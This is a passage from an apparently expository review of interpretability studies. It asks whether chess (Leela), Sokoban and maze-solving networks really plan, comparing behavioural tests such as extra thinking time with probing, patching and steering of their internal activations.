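The Sokoban agent did better when given extra time, so researchers could ask more precisely whether its plan improved during those extra steps. Leela runs in a single pass, so it has no equivalent behaviour to compare with its internals. Jenner and colleagues chose which puzzles to examine by comparing Leela with a weaker network, but they got the idea that future moves would be stored on their own squares from the network's design.

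## Cases where behaviour and internal mechanism disagree

A behavioural test for planning can miss a network that computes future moves. It can also pass a network that doesn't, or one whose method fails on slightly different problems. The best-documented misses come from Leela. Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead in puzzles that Leela solves, and Sandmann and colleagues then repeated those tests on puzzles where it plays the wrong move.

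### Reading a move from every layer of Leela

Leela normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer. To get them from earlier layers, Sandmann and colleagues adapted a technique called the *logit lens*. They run the network up to a chosen layer, leave out everything that later layers would add, and feed the result into the part of the network that scores moves. They still apply the later layers' rescaling steps, because the scoring part was trained on activations that had gone through them.

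This gives each layer a policy that can play whole games. The table shows the policies' ratings from a tournament among them, with layers numbered from 0 to 14.

| Policy read from | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

In a typical mate in two, the network's preferred move changes across its layers, from a queen move to captures, a check, a quiet rook move and finally the winning knight sacrifice. Until the late layers, the ranking of moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking. But a low rating doesn't prove that a layer has computed little, since later layers may still have to turn its results into move scores.

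### Forgotten puzzles

A *forgotten puzzle* is one that an intermediate policy solves but the final policy doesn't. Some are immediate checkmates. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the team found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. The team also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Leela can therefore finish these combinations but fails to find the first move.

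An intermediate layer could also find the right move by luck. Early layers favour captures and checks, and more than three-quarters of the right moves in the forgotten set are captures, while a similar share are checks. A crude preference for such moves would solve many of these puzzles without look-ahead. But in 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, and only the final feed-forward component, which processes each square separately, displaces it. A lucky guess from an early layer would be unlikely to last that long.

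The look-ahead tests also succeed on the forgotten puzzles:

- **Patching.** The third move's target square has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, as it does in solved puzzles.
- **Attention.** Removing the single connection in head L12H12 from the third move's target to the first's has a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections in 61.6% of cases. In one mate in two, it cuts the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.
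- **Probing.** A probe identifies the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the difference probably comes from the positions themselves.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead "operates normally" in these positions. There is good evidence that look-ahead is present, but it may not be the only source of the right answer. The team cut the L12H12 connection in the forgotten puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the right move ranked first at the penultimate layer. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the other 70%, other connections or rules of thumb helped keep it first.

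A behavioural test that compares Leela's value estimates after different moves would catch many of these cases. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate is higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose. This fits the earlier tournament, in which Leela solved more puzzles with its value estimates than with its policy. However, the test does the first step of look-ahead for the network by playing each move on the board.

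### A late preference for safe moves

In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they took concepts such as king safety from Stockfish 8 and calculated how much each layer's policy would change them on average:

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

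π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m under the policy from layer ℓ, c(s) is the concept's value in the current position, and c(s_m) is its value after the move. Policies from early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Those from later layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The team then pushed the activations against this preference. They calculated the direction g in which a small change in a layer's activations would most increase the final policy's preference for a concept, using positions from general play. They added this direction to the activations h:

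h′ = h + α · n · g / ‖g‖

The factor n is the average size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. Weakening layer 13's response to the opponent's threats worked best. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Random directions had much less effect. With the same settings, the network solved 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

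This supports the idea that a preference for safety overrides many correct solutions. In the general set, however, the steering not only recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Bold moves are correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so a network that plays more boldly should solve more puzzles even where it had no answer to recover. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that the network did have an answer available for many of them, although they may also have been easier to begin with.

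These figures also allow a rough estimate of how common forgetting is. Leela fails 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles. If x of them are forgotten, then

0.624x + 0.344(1,140 − x) ≈ 519

which gives x ≈ 450. About 40% of Leela's failures on this set would then be puzzles that one of its layers had solved. Anyone who took every failure as a sign that the network had not found the winning move would be wrong in those cases, at least if the intermediate solutions were more than luck.

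### What training would have asked for

Leela's policy is trained to match a search program, not to solve puzzles, so its training might have required the quiet moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle with its original settings. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. Measured by the network's training loss, the penultimate layer was closer to the search's output than the final layer was in 77.5% of cases.

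The network therefore fails by the standard of its own training objective. These positions probably never came up in training, where caution usually worked. The final layer does improve play overall, adding about 600 rating points in the tournament. It also helps the full engine find the right move with less search on solved puzzles, but on forgotten ones the engine needs more search to overcome the layer's effect.

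The team found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the causes in only one. They also do not explain how the late layers implement the preference for safety.

### A Sokoban plan that the waiting test cannot reach

Because a ResNet has no memory between moves, the thinking-time test can't show whether it plans. Guez and colleagues recognised in 2019 that a deep ResNet could in principle carry out an iterative procedure while choosing a single move.

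Two teams later looked for a plan in ResNets that play Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet for 250 million steps and applied their usual probes to single squares. The probes for box directions became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the player's path up to about the sixteenth. This suggests the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the player should move. In one example, the plan the probes read from the early blocks takes two boxes to the same target, and the plan in later blocks redirects one of them.

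They also added probe directions to the ResNet's activations, as they had with the DRC, and could make it take the longer route, but they had to multiply the directions by four. The interventions worked very well at the first block for both the player's route and the box's route, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks. The team suggest that the first block forms a rough plan, which is easier to change before later blocks refine it. They call the evidence "preliminary".

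Taufeeque and colleagues studied a nine-block ResNet trained for 2 billion steps. A probe that read all the blocks together predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5%, about as well as their probe on the DRC. Probes on single blocks reached at most 63.9%, so different blocks may hold different parts of the plan. The plan did not improve from one move to the next, as expected for a network without memory.

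The two accounts differ on whether the plan affects the ResNet's actions. In their introduction, Taufeeque and colleagues claim a "causal plan representation in a ResNet model", but their appendix reports only probes for this network. They also list only their third finding, pacing, as holding for the ResNet. This must be a numbering error, because they write in the appendix that a network without memory can't pace and that only the finding about plans applies. The causal evidence therefore comes only from Bush and colleagues, who used hand-made levels.

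When the DRC and the ResNet were equally good at ordinary levels, the DRC had no clear advantage on medium ones. Planning in both kinds of network would help to explain this earlier result. Whether a network can use extra time depends on whether it has a suitable memory, so this ability is not a reliable test of planning.

### Maze networks that improve with more iterations

The opposite error is easiest to see in networks that take a picture of a maze and mark the path from start to finish. They learn from correct solutions instead of reward. They apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so researchers can run them for longer by adding iterations.

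In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a network to solve small mazes in six iterations, then examined its output after each iteration. In their example, two routes lead away from the start after the fourth iteration, and only the correct one remains by the seventh. After two correct iterations, a few pixels become wrong. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal and colleagues trained a network on 9×9 mazes with 30 iterations, and it solved an 801×801 maze when given 10,000 iterations. By comparison, the DRC's gain from extra computation soon levels off.

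Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested the network from the 2022 study on mazes that differed from its training mazes in more than size. The training mazes all started at a dead end and contained no loops. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze up to 99×99 that shared these features. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Adding loops also made accuracy fall rapidly. More iterations did not help in either case.

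The mistakes on mazes with loops gave a clue to the method. *Dead-end filling* is a simple way to solve a maze:

1. Find an open square with only one open neighbour, leaving out the start and the finish.
2. Block that square.
3. Repeat until no such squares remain.

Dead-end filling leaves only the correct path in a maze without loops, but it also leaves any loops in the answer, because a loop has no dead end. The network's output matched dead-end filling's in 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes, including mazes where both were wrong. But the network often fails when the start has several neighbours, which dead-end filling handles correctly, so the network has learned only an approximation of the algorithm.

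Dead-end filling removes squares by a local rule until only a route remains. It does not need to represent a sequence of future moves or compare routes. A process that is not search can therefore improve greatly with extra time and narrow its answer step by step. If the 2021 network works in a similar way, the two routes in its output may just be squares it has not yet eliminated.

The DRC does something similar when negative values spread back from a dead end, so part of its gain from thinking time may come from this kind of elimination. But it also extends routes from boxes and targets and uses them to choose its actions. Taufeeque and colleagues note that earlier work treats the DRC's success on larger boards as evidence of algorithmic reasoning. The maze results are a reason for caution about that inference, because the maze network handled every size tested but still failed over a quarter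 of small mazes after a minor change to the start.

More varied training only partly solved the problem. When Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with a few loops, overall accuracy rose sharply, but the networks became worse at larger mazes. The team could no longer match the networks' answers to any particular algorithm.

They also found that after 3,000 iterations on 59×59 mazes, the original network was alternating between two internal states in 98 of 100 cases, yet its answers were correct. Another network always settled into a single state but was less accurate on large mazes. Whether a network's internal state settles therefore appears to be a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

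*NeuralSolver* (2024) gives a more favourable picture of a different maze solver, which chooses the player's next move instead of drawing the whole path. Partway through processing one maze, the difference between the network's current internal state and its final one traces the best route from the player to the goal. The predicted move becomes correct only after the state around the player has settled. This looks like route information reaching the player, but the evidence comes from visualising the activations, and no intervention showed that the network uses the route.

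### Which Sokoban networks researchers have opened

Researchers cannot yet measure how often a Sokoban agent without a plan would still benefit from extra time, because they would need a group of agents known to have no plan, and nobody has reported a fully trained one. Most of the networks they chose to examine had already passed the behavioural test. Bush and colleagues, for example, say that the DRC's planning-like behaviour motivated their study.

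| Network | Gains from thinking steps | Readable plan | Changing the plan changes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,9) | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,1) | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| ResNet | Cannot be tested | Yes | Yes, in one of two studies |
| Plain LSTM | No | Not reported | Not reported |

So far, four agent designs have passed the test, and all four turned out to have a plan. But even if they were a random sample of all agents that pass, this result would still occur 5% of the time if 53% of such agents had no plan (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). They are not a random sample, because all four are versions of the same network.

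It would also help to know whether probes find plans in agents that fail the behavioural test. The early checkpoints of the DRC are a partial control, because they did not reliably benefit from extra time and had no clearly readable plan. However, they were also much worse at the game.

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained several Sokoban agents for 25 million steps and tried to predict each one's next five actions, with and without access to its internals. For MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game and a built-in search, access to its plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Access to the DRC's hidden activations improved accuracy only moderately, as did access to those of an ordinary convolutional agent that the team had classed as "non-planning".

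The similarity could mean that the convolutional agent also had a plan, which the later ResNet results make plausible, or that activations of any kind are easier to learn from than the raw board. Chung and colleagues mention both possibilities and leave the question open. Their DRC was also early in training, when its plan may still have been poor.

The plain LSTM is the obvious network to examine next, because Guez and colleagues found no gain from giving it extra steps and none of the later Sokoban studies described here probed it. If it has a plan that affects its moves, then the thinking-time test can miss planning, whereas the absence of a plan would be some evidence that the test separates planners from other agents.

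A fair comparison would use DRC(1,1) rather than the larger DRC, because the LSTM in the thinking-time test had one layer and one tick. The LSTM's memory has no grid, so researchers could not read the plan one square at a time and would need probes that use the whole memory. Such probes have many more weights and could compute more of the route themselves, so the usual comparisons and interventions would matter even more.
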